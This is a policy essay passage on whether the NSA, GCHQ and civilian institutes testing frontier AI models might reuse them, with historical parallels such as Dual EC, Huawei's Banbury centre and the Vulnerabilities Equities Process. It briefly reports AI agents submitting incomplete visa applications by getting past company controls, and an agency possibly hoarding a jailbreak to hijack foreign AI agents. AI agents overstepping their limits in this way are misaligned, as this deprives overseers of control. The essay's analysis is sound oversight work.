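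### Secrecy and publication

The case for cleared partners is that they keep secrets better. An intelligence agency vets its staff, isolates its networks, and can have leakers prosecuted. A civilian centre with $10 million a year cannot afford equivalent protection against foreign spies. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into the email of the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI. But intelligence agencies lose secrets too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. A few weeks later, the WannaCry attack used one of them and disrupted British hospitals.

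Even perfect secrecy at the NSA or GCHQ would protect a developer only from outsiders. It would not stop the agency itself from reusing the developer's model, and it would make any reuse harder to discover.

A civilian body that publishes its results is easier to check than an agency that classifies them. In late 2024, the two institutes issued joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, describing the tests and the results. A developer that hosts the model during testing can compare such a report with its own logs. If the logs contain thousands of questions about a foreign telephone network and none appear in the report, the developer can ask why. If the assessment is classified, the developer may never learn which questions were part of the test.

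Publication is a limited safeguard, however. A report on how well a model hacks doesn't show who kept the model's answers. Budd, who praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, called for publication "to the extent possible", but not as a way to restrain the state. In Britain the Freedom of Information Act covers AISI as part of a government department, but exempts information supplied by or relating to GCHQ. The exemption therefore hides the work that most worries developers, which is AISI's work involving GCHQ, more than the rest of what AISI does.

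Some critics told the AP they have the opposite worry about CAISI, that because it is so close to the White House, its findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Publication helps here as well, since a finding is harder to soften when other researchers can repeat the test.

The two cases are compatible if the civilian institute holds the agreement, keeps the records and publishes what it can, while cleared specialists join only the tests that need them. CAISI worked roughly like this until June 2026. The halt ended publication but left the security partners in place, so developers lost some accountability without getting better protection for their secrets. Officials needed only to issue an instruction, because no statute requires CAISI to publish, and British ministers could stop AISI from publishing in the same way.

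## The National Security Agency as tester and user

The second premise of the fear about testing is that the agencies have their own uses for the models they test. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the best place to check this premise, because President Trump gave the agency two new jobs in June 2026. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which put the NSA's director in charge of designating covered frontier models. In a memorandum three days later, he told the NSA, the armed forces and the other intelligence agencies to give their staff the best models available.

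The agency's director also oversees the protection of the government's classified and military networks, as National Manager, and commands US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in computer networks. General Joshua Rudd, who holds these posts, promised "a strategic balance between the distinct roles" in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his confirmation. The order and the memorandum then added to his duties.

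### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, until 1 August to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary scheme for early access. The benchmark is a set of tasks that measure how well a model can hack. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

The order gives this decision to the NSA's director, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The text in the Federal Register leaves some doubt about whether he only sets the threshold or also decides which models pass it. Most commentators assume he does both. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored.

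The threshold counts only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is mediocre at breaking into computers. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien) collects responses from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One of them, Theo Bearman, wanted the threshold to also take account of biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, and of models' ability to do AI research by themselves. O'Brien pointed out that companies use their most capable models internally, often long before releasing them, and may never release some of them. The early-access period is counted back from a planned release, so a model with no release date could easily fall outside it.

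Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These are selected organisations, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that get the model before the public so that they can strengthen their defences. If a developer planned to release a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have access from the beginning of September.

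The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. This is the closest the order comes to state control over who may use a model, although a developer can decline this part too. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners. It requires protections for developers' confidential information and intellectual property, and it rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence.

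An earlier draft of the executive order set the access period at 90 days, and Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The draft had already suggested that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies to lead. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) noted that those agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models.

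### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, is about using AI. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration, whose bureaucracy Trump blamed for slow adoption. The new memorandum requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Agencies had until 3 October to revise their purchasing rules so that staff could quickly get the latest models from several suppliers. The stated aim was to close the gap between what the public and those staff can use.

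Under the memorandum, the NSA helps write standard methods for testing AI in national security work. Its AI Security Center offers to help developers protect their models from theft, including theft by distillation. This help can include joint red-teaming, vetting a company's staff and securing its data centres. The NSA also works with other agencies to set up "joint AI data and model exchanges" to share models across separate secure networks. The memorandum does not specify which models will go into these exchanges or whether their developers have to agree.

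These tasks can support each other. An agency that helps defend a company's data centre against Chinese hackers benefits the company, and probably knows more about that threat than the company does. But the agency also learns where the model weights are and who can access them, which would help a state that later wanted to take the weights.

Agencies must also ensure, by contract "or other means", that no company "possesses the capability" to disable an AI system that military personnel depend on, or to make major changes to it without the government's approval. This is hard to reconcile with hosted access, because a developer can always switch off a model that runs on its own computers, even if a contract forbids it. Taken literally, the requirement pushes agencies towards running models on government machines, where the weights are easiest to copy.

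*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some NSA staff could no longer use Anthropic's most capable model, which showed how dependent the agency was on the company. Anthropic had switched the model off because of the government's own export controls, so a contract with the company would not have prevented the interruption, though a copy on the NSA's machines might have.

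The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". A company could therefore lose its ordinary government business while an agency continued to test its models.

NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship, and keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for how their staff use it. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid lip service to civil liberties. These limits protect citizens, but they don't stop an agency from using a model in ways its developer never agreed to.

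### The unpublished framework and "all the models"

The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. It was still hidden on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders also can't tell how strongly the framework protects developers.

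In August the White House told the main developers that the testing scheme would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. This is a large gap for safety, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. But the exclusion matters little to the NSA as a user, since it can copy published weights like anyone else. The voluntary scheme is most useful to the agency for closed models, which it can't get without the developer's cooperation.

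On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models", and said the agency would "take advantage of that". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported that he described many conversations with developers, but he did not name them or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. It added that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government environment, or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which he meant, though each would give the agency a very different degree of control over a model.

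His remarks are still good evidence for the second premise, because he was talking about an effort to obtain and deploy AI as well as to carry out the new testing orders, and he did not separate the two. He also knows how the agency might use a model that hacks well. According to the NSA, he was once technical director of the targeting office in Tailored Access Operations, the part of the agency that broke into foreign computers. He told the conference that people would always "double-, triple-check" the models' output to make sure the agency complied with the law. That promise covers surveillance law, but a developer's terms of use may be much stricter.

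The agency wants models for other work too. In September its cybersecurity chief said that AI would help analysts search very large stores of data, and would do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). A good general-purpose model could do this work without being exceptional at hacking, so the agency's interest is unlikely to stop at models above the classified threshold.

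### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. The force gives the intelligence agencies a larger role in AI policy. Its head, Jay Clayton, also oversees the NSA and the other agencies as director of national intelligence. The other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

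The force has 120 days to write a report, due at the start of February 2027. Under its charter, it is to review the risks from AI and how companies now report hacks and other incidents to the government. It is also to suggest ways to strengthen the government's response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. None of these tasks puts the force in charge of testing models.

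Clayton has focused on incidents. During tests between May and August, AI agents developed by Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton cited this as an example of why the force was considering mandatory reporting, and said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). Mandatory reports would give officials information about models that does not depend on voluntary testing. A useful report would have to explain what the model did and how it got past the company's controls, and some of that would be just as interesting to an agency that wanted to use the model.

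The force has so far dealt with companies on a voluntary basis. On 3 December its members met the six companies that had signed September's accord with the White House. The companies agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Justice Department has set up its own task force as its main contact with Clayton's group. The task force's founding memorandum covers protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), but does not address misuse by American agencies.

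### The Mythos exercise

American intelligence agencies ran Anthropic's Mythos model against their own secure systems, and this exercise is the hardest case for separating testing from use. Anthropic had held the model back from the public because it was so good at finding unknown flaws in software, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important systems first. The NSA was among the roughly 40 organisations that had access by May. Curry (2026) reported in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* that the agency was looking for flaws in Microsoft's software and comparing the model with its other tools.

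Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, first made the exercise on classified systems public at a banking committee hearing on 11 June, when he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Rudd. Later that month, the unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours, but did not confirm that it had exploited them. The official also said that the exercise was part of Project Glasswing. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

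The two accounts differ because the official did not confirm that Mythos broke into the systems, or that it found flaws in almost all of them. The difference matters because an attacker who finds a vulnerability must still exploit it, avoid detection and reach something worth taking. Warner may have compressed what Rudd told him, or Rudd may have described results that the official preferred not to discuss. Until someone publishes more, the safe conclusion is that Mythos quickly found some real weaknesses in systems that the government takes great care to protect.

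The exercise was probably a rather poor test of the model. A benchmark has known answers, but nobody knows how many flaws a real network contains. The testers could count the flaws that Mythos found, but not the ones it missed. They could still learn something by comparing its results with those of human hackers or older tools, as the NSA reportedly did with Microsoft's software.

The exercise makes more sense as a test of the networks. Organisations often pay hackers to attack their systems and report what they find, and here the agencies had a model do some of that work. The agencies could use the results to decide what to repair, which was also the purpose of Project Glasswing. They were using the model as a tool with Anthropic's agreement, so this was not appropriation. The exercise took place under Anthropic's own programme, so it is little evidence of how the order's framework works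 in practice.

But the same skill works on anyone's network. In August The New York Times reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA was trying out Mythos, both to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Defense One relayed the report and added that the NSA had obtained exceptions in its dealings with Anthropic, so these uses may be within the agreed terms.

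Officials could truthfully call the work on foreign networks an evaluation. But if the agency used real Chinese networks, or data collected from them, the work would also produce a list of ways to break into those networks. A replica with invented flaws would avoid this, and the press accounts don't say which the agency used. The agency's description of its purpose is therefore a poor guide, and it is more useful to ask what happens to the model's answers. If testers score the answers and delete them, the agency has tested a model. If the answers go to the people who maintain an American network, the agency has improved that network's defences. If they go to the people who plan operations against foreign networks, it has used the model for espionage or attack.

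The second premise is therefore true of the NSA. An official has confirmed that American intelligence agencies used Mythos on their own systems. The reports of work on foreign networks come from unnamed officials, but such work is what one would expect of a signals-intelligence agency.

Even an agency that wants to use a model has little reason to risk a scandal by copying it during a test if it can buy the model or borrow it under an agreement. Mythos may also have been replaceable. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The temptation to copy a model is probably greatest when it is well ahead of the others and its developer refuses to allow the use an agency wants. Developers do sometimes refuse, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon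 over military use.

### The case for the NSA as tester

NSA staff know how hard a piece of hacking is. They know which flaws human experts would find in a day and what the agency's own tools can do, so they can tell when a model has found something those tools missed. Keeping the benchmark classified also keeps its tasks out of training data, so a model is much less likely than on a public test to do well because it has already seen the answers.

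The agency can also act on what it finds. Executive Order 14409 includes it in a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. If the NSA learns in September that a new model can break into a common type of server, the owners could patch many of those servers before the public gets the model in November.

An episode from early December supports this argument. Leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. The NSA had a reason to keep quiet, since it spends much of its time trying to read other people's encrypted messages, but it publicly urged the operators of sensitive government networks to "immediately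 accelerate" their move to stronger methods.

The NSA's warning is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the agency did not describe the weaknesses or name the companies. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA spoke of a "significant threat", while a joint statement it issued with CISA and the national cyber director said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". American networks relied on the same encryption as everyone else, so staying silent would have endangered the agency's own side. The agency would lose much less by staying silent about a flaw in equipment that mostly foreign governments use.

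The NSA also has the advantage of speed, because it already has the cleared staff and classified networks it needs. But the wish for speed also brings testing and use closer together. Bearman, who largely favoured the order, argued that evaluators need the full 30 days, "alongside the government leveraging the model's capabilities for defensive purposes". He assumed that the government would test and use a model in the same month.

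### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that nobody outside the government can check the NSA's method. The agency's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposed that evaluations be checked by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff. It also recommended that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

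The NSA has good reason to keep the tasks in a hacking benchmark secret, because publishing them would help hostile developers train for it and could reveal which weaknesses the United States knows about. It has less reason to hide everything else. It could publish the kinds of ability it measures, or how often two teams of testers reach the same result, without giving any task away. The research centres would help too, but mostly with catching errors. The Federation of American Scientists points out that they don't depend on AI developers for money. They do, however, depend on the government, and often on the Pentagon, so a developer worried about what the NSA might do with its model would still be trusting one part of the defence establishment to watch another.

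The conflict of roles is harder to answer. The lower the NSA sets the threshold, the more models it can ask to see early. Its director is supposed to base the threshold on how dangerous a model is, but he also runs an organisation that would like to use as many good models as possible. To him, a model that is excellent at hacking is both a risk and an asset. Defenders can correctly reply that he has to consult civilian officials, that developers can refuse access, and that people who break into computers for a living are the best judges of whether a machine can do it. But none of this stops testers from passing a model's answers to colleagues elsewhere in the agency. Separate staff and records might prevent that, but neither the order nor the published part of NSPM-11 requires them. A classified annex to the memorandum or the unpublished framework could do so.

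Attackers could also steal what the agency collects. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. It expected developers who take part to face more probing questions about how they design and train their models. A foreign spy who got into the testing programme could learn about several companies' models at once. The NSA can reply that it protects secrets better than most companies do. That is probably true compared with the companies' offices, but less clear compared with their most heavily guarded servers.

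Finally, some critics think the voluntary scheme works like a licence. Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote of the order: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA could presumably test the publicly sold version of a model and designate it without the developer's cooperation. Customers and investors might then treat the label as a warning. Conner went further, calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

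Under the order, however, a developer can ignore the scheme and release its model on the day it planned, so the scheme is not a licence, which an official could refuse. The Congressional Research Service saw a risk that major developers would decline to take part and leave gaps. Declining is risky for developers because the government has powers outside the scheme, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. Developers also want to keep selling to the government. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies pitching safety ideas in August to keep receiving federal contracts, and members of Congress complaining that the administration's approach was "ad-hoc".

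So the scheme is probably close to compulsory for a company with large government contracts, and much less so for one without them. The best evidence against Koopman and Conner's view would be a large developer refusing early access, releasing a covered model on schedule and keeping its contracts. That would be hard to detect while the government keeps the framework and the benchmark secret.

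## Earlier cases of security agencies examining private technology

Outsiders can't yet see what the NSA does with the models it tests. But security agencies have had trusted access to civilian technology for decades, and documents from some older cases are now public. These cases involve a random-number standard, Chinese telephone equipment, Western software sold to Russia and China, and software flaws that agencies find themselves.

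### The NSA's random-number generator

Encryption programs make their secret keys from random numbers, so an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages. In 2006 NIST, the standards institute that now houses CAISI, published a standard with four approved ways of generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the NSA. Kelsey (2014), a cryptographer at NIST, confirmed this in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*.

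Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Adding n copies of a point P gives another point, nP. This is easy to compute, but on a curve as large as the standard's nobody knows a practical way to get back from nP to n. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number called its state. In each round it does three things:

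1. It multiplies P by the state and takes the x-coordinate of the result as a new number, r.
2. It outputs the x-coordinate of rQ, without the first 16 bits.
3. It takes the x-coordinate of rP as its next state.

Someone who sees the output can nearly reconstruct rQ, but needs rP to predict what comes next. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that some number e must satisfy P = eQ. Anyone who knows e can multiply rQ by it to get rP, since e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP. That reveals the next state and therefore every later output.

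The 16 missing bits add little protection, because the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities and check them against the start of the next output. On the smallest of the standard's curves, each round produces 30 bytes, and Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* reports that an attacker needs 32. Programs often send that much random data unencrypted when they set up a secure connection.

Nobody can calculate e from P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have picked e first and used it to compute one point from the other without anyone else being able to tell. The standard did not explain where Q came from. Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anyone had planted a back door on purpose. Schneier was blunter in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, writing that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor".

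NIST kept recommending the standard for six years after this warning. According to Project Bullrun, members of a standards committee had already raised the problem before 2007, and Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen's *Dual EC* (2015) describes how the algorithm avoided changes that would have destroyed the back door. In September 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about the agency's efforts to weaken encryption. The first stories did not name a standard, but The New York Times soon identified Dual EC, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). NIST "strongly" advised everyone to stop using it, and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of RSA's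 products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product.

The NSA has never confirmed that it knew the secret number e, so the case for a deliberate back door rests on the leaked documents, the design and the agency's conduct. In 2015 its director of research conceded only that the agency should have dropped its support for Dual EC once outsiders had shown the danger. It is still hard to think of an innocent reason why the NSA kept promoting a slow generator with an unexplained constant.

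Others could use the weakness too. In 2015 Juniper Networks found that intruders had altered the software in its firewalls, which used Dual EC with a different Q. Researchers later showed that the intruders had replaced that Q with their own, which would have let them read private traffic.

### The Computer Security Act and NIST's dependence on the NSA

Congress had tried to keep the NSA out of this position. In 1984 President Reagan gave the agency a leading role in protecting sensitive government computers, including unclassified ones. The NSA had also been asking academics to submit cryptography papers for review. Many in Congress objected to the agency's role in computer security, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 had the civilian body that became NIST a year later write the security standards for unclassified federal computers, with technical advice from the NSA.

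NIST had far fewer cryptographers than the NSA. A 1989 memorandum between the two agencies set up a joint working group with equal numbers from each, and critics complained that it gave the NSA back much of the influence Congress had taken away. A 2002 law replaced the act but kept the basic division of responsibilities. It directs NIST to consult the NSA and other agencies to avoid conflicting standards.

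After the Snowden disclosures, NIST asked its outside advisers to review how it had approved Dual EC. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014) drew on reports from seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. The committee concluded that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". It told NIST to hire more technical staff, use open competitions more, and ask for changes to any requirement to work with the NSA that hindered its independence. Rivest thought that few people had used Dual EC but that the damage to NIST's credibility was "considerable", according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*.

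In this case, the NSA had influence over what companies would build, and apparently used it to make their products easier to spy on. Nobody gave it a company's technology to examine, so the nearest parallel in AI is the advice that agencies give to developers and to CAISI. Anthropic could check that the NNSA's list of warning signs worked on examples, but it couldn't check what a fully classified list would have added. An agency that wanted a gap in a safeguard could leave one through this kind of advice.

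I see no sign that any agency has done this, and a nuclear agency has little reason to want a model that helps bomb-makers. The NSA's interests are more mixed, because it may want to get past safeguards on hacking or read what foreigners type into a model. CAISI has a small budget and depends on other agencies for expertise, much as NIST did. Putting a civilian body in charge, as in 1987, won't do much good if that body can't tell when its adviser is wrong.

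### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The British case looks much more like model testing. In the early 2000s BT, Britain's largest telephone company, chose the Chinese company Huawei to supply part of its network. As Huawei won more British customers, the government worried that Huawei's equipment might contain flaws or hidden back doors that China could exploit. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists could examine its products and their source code, the instructions programmers write.

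These specialists worked for Huawei but needed the same level of clearance as members of the intelligence services. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 to a "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ employees to do the work. The *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) promised a review by the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch.

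Darroch decided to leave the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll. His review, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), argued that this was the best way to keep full access to the company's products, code and engineers. Huawei had nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of its suppliers, which would have complicated giving their code to outsiders. But Darroch gave GCHQ the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff, and proposed an oversight board with a chair from GCHQ and a deputy chair from Huawei. The board began work in 2014.

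The published reports on the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) were unusually frank. In 2019 the centre completed 42 product evaluations with about 40 staff, and found so many basic weaknesses that the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) could offer only "limited" assurance about the equipment. Huawei had introduced a major new problem while repairing one set of critical flaws. The NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that Huawei had fixed every reported vulnerability during 2020, but that its engineering had not improved overall.

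The centre also struggled to show that the source code it reviewed matched the software running in British networks. Unless it could show this, it could not rely on the review. It first tried in 2011 and failed because Huawei was sending it only part of the code. By the end of 2019 it had matched the code for eight versions of Huawei's products. Testers of AI models have the same problem when a developer updates a model during the test or releases a slightly different one afterwards.

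The arrangement gave GCHQ valuable information. From 2012 the centre reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details so that British networks could protect themselves first, as it did in 2019. Huawei's equipment was used in 140 countries, so for a while GCHQ knew how to attack foreign networks through a flaw that Huawei could not yet repair.

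There is no public evidence that GCHQ exploited any of these flaws. The Shape of Code blog post *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019) raises the possibility that exploiting them was the centre's real purpose, because its staff needed such high clearance. But the staff handled details of weaknesses in Britain's own networks, which is reason enough to vet them thoroughly.

The safeguards would not have revealed such misuse, though. Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, audited the centre's independence from Huawei every year, but nobody published an audit of its independence from GCHQ. The board's terms also let GCHQ direct the centre's research into tools and techniques, and placed that research outside the board's remit. A confidentiality clause covered information that members received through the board, but the published terms did not similarly limit what GCHQ did with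 the flaw reports. A developer negotiating a test today might want an auditor to check the testers' independence from both the developer and the security agency.

American intelligence took source code from Huawei by hacking rather than through a review. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in China and copied code for some products. The agency also hoped to use Huawei's equipment to spy on the countries that bought it. The United States had no centre like the one in Banbury, so this was a case of a state taking technology without testing it.

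In July 2020 the British government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions were forcing Huawei to redesign its products with different components, and the NCSC feared it could no longer provide enough assurance about them. The centre's discoveries had added to the doubts about Huawei, but the immediate reason for the order was that testing had become harder. A government might likewise restrict an AI model whose developer refuses tests, because it doesn't know what the model can do.

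### Source-code reviews for Russia and China

Western software companies have also let foreign states inspect their products, usually to get permission to sell them. Russia and China commonly require these reviews to check software for American back doors, according to Silicon UK's *HPE Allowed Russian Military To Review Code Of Pentagon Security Tool*. In 2003 Microsoft agreed to show both governments parts of the Windows source code. The Chinese reviewer was a state testing centre that researchers later linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

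More is public about the Russian reviews, which Cisco, IBM and SAP all allowed. Engineers often read the code in "clean rooms", according to a June 2017 Reuters investigation (Fortune, 2017). Alexey Markov, who heads Echelon, a testing company accredited by Russia's FSB security service, said that the software companies controlled these rooms and that no one could alter or transfer data there.

A second Reuters investigation that October found a more sensitive case, in which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let Echelon review ArcSight, a program that alerts organisations to attacks on their networks, in 2016. The Pentagon used ArcSight widely, but a spokeswoman told Reuters that HPE had not informed the agency that maintains the Pentagon's networks, and that military contracts did not specifically require it to, according to Fortune (2017). Markov said that Echelon had to report any flaws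 to the Russian government but always told the software's maker as well (The Register, *HPE coughed up source code for Pentagon's IT defenses to ... Russia*, 2017).

Six former American intelligence officials thought the review could help Russia find weaknesses and blind the US military to an attack, Security Affairs reported. HPE replied that neither the source code nor its products had been compromised. Symantec, a rival, had already refused to let Russia review one of its products, according to Computing.

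Nobody has publicly shown that Russia or China attacked anyone with a flaw found in one of these reviews, or that a reviewer copied the code. This is limited reassurance, because a reviewer can remember a flaw and write it down later, and an attack that uses it might not reveal how the attacker learned of it. China has since required companies to report new flaws in their products to the government within two days, which gives it another source of such information. Congress responded to the risk in 2018 with a law that requires suppliers to tell the Pentagon if certain foreign governments have reviewed their code.

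A clean room resembles white-box access to a model on the developer's premises. In both, the visitor may study the inside of the product but may not take it away. This protects a model's weights fairly well, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. It gives much less protection to a jailbreak, which may be only a few sentences long, or to an idea about how the developer trained the model.

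### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Agencies also find flaws in private technology without asking permission. They can tell the maker, which repairs the flaw for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into computers. The American government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House described the process publicly in 2014, when it denied that the NSA had known about a serious flaw called Heartbleed. A civil liberties group then sued for the rules, and the White House published a full charter in November 2017.

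Under the charter, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the maker and the public submits it to a review board. The board includes intelligence and defence bodies and the Departments of Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security. It considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying or military operations. The board starts from a presumption of disclosure, and if it decides to keep a flaw secret, it must review that decision later. The NSA runs the secretariat, so it keeps the board's records, including those on the NSA's own requests.

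The government's figures on the software flaws it discloses are hard to interpret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review, but not how long it had used them first. For 2023 the government reported disclosing 39 flaws, but not how many it had kept. The flaws it keeps can be serious. The NSA reportedly exploited one flaw in Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft about it only after learning that hackers had stolen a tool that relied on it. Others later used that tool in the WannaCry attack.

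The process should cover flaws found by an AI model, because the charter applies to new flaws the government discovers, whether a person or a program found them. If the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos to find an unknown flaw in Microsoft's software, the agency would normally have to submit it. But the charter allows agreements with partners to restrict what the government discloses, and some of its details are classified. A developer that lends its model to the NSA could therefore ask the agency to agree to report every flaw the model finds to the software's maker. Without such an agreement, the developer has to trust the board to decide whether to disclose the flaws.

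The number of flaws may be a bigger problem. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Mythos, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026). Only three warranted an entry in the standard public catalogue of flaws, so many were probably minor. Even so, a committee of officials from about ten departments can't debate flaws one at a time if models find thousands. The committee would have to group flaws or let agencies decide more cases alone, and letting agencies decide alone would favour secrecy.

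Flaws in a model fit the charter less well. A bug in the software that runs a model on a server is an ordinary vulnerability. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because the charter excludes some misuse of a product's normal features, and a jailbreak only involves entering text, as any user does. The charter predates today's models and does not mention them. An agency could argue that a jailbreak falls outside it, and would have a motive to do so. For example, if a foreign ministry relied on AI agents built on an American model, the agency could benefit from keeping secret a hidden instruction that took control of them.

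The charter also doesn't cover a model's abilities. An agency that discovers how well a model can plan an attack hasn't found a vulnerability, so the board has no say over whether the agency keeps the results to itself. Britain's GCHQ published a similar process in 2018, which is also about flaws in technology.

### Misused trust and stolen products

Of these cases, Dual EC provides by far the best evidence that an agency abused a trusted position. The NSA apparently used its standing as an expert adviser to weaken products it was supposed to help protect. It also kept the Windows flaw behind WannaCry secret for years while American companies and hospitals remained exposed. Both cases support the fear that an agency will put its own uses first when it has the chance.

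There is much less evidence that agencies steal products through reviews. There is no public proof that GCHQ, Russia or China did so, and the NSA got Huawei's code by hacking, not through a review. But the older cases may understate the danger for AI. GCHQ had little use for Huawei's code except to look for flaws in it, because it did not want to run a telephone network. An agency that copied an AI model could use it for hacking, translation or sorting intercepted messages.

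A successful theft might also have stayed secret. Mathematicians showed in 2007 that Dual EC could contain a back door, but it was withdrawn only after an insider's leak six years later, and copying a file doesn't even leave a suspicious constant for outsiders to study. The lack of known thefts is therefore somewhat reassuring for a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers, where it can watch for copying, but much less so for one that has put a copy on an agency's machines.

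## What an agency may keep and reuse after a test

Even if an agency never holds a model's weights, it comes away from a test with its own questions, the model's answers, any jailbreaks its staff discovered, and its estimates of what the model can do. The third premise of the fear about testing is that the rules on keeping and reusing this material don't stop an agency from using it for its own purposes.

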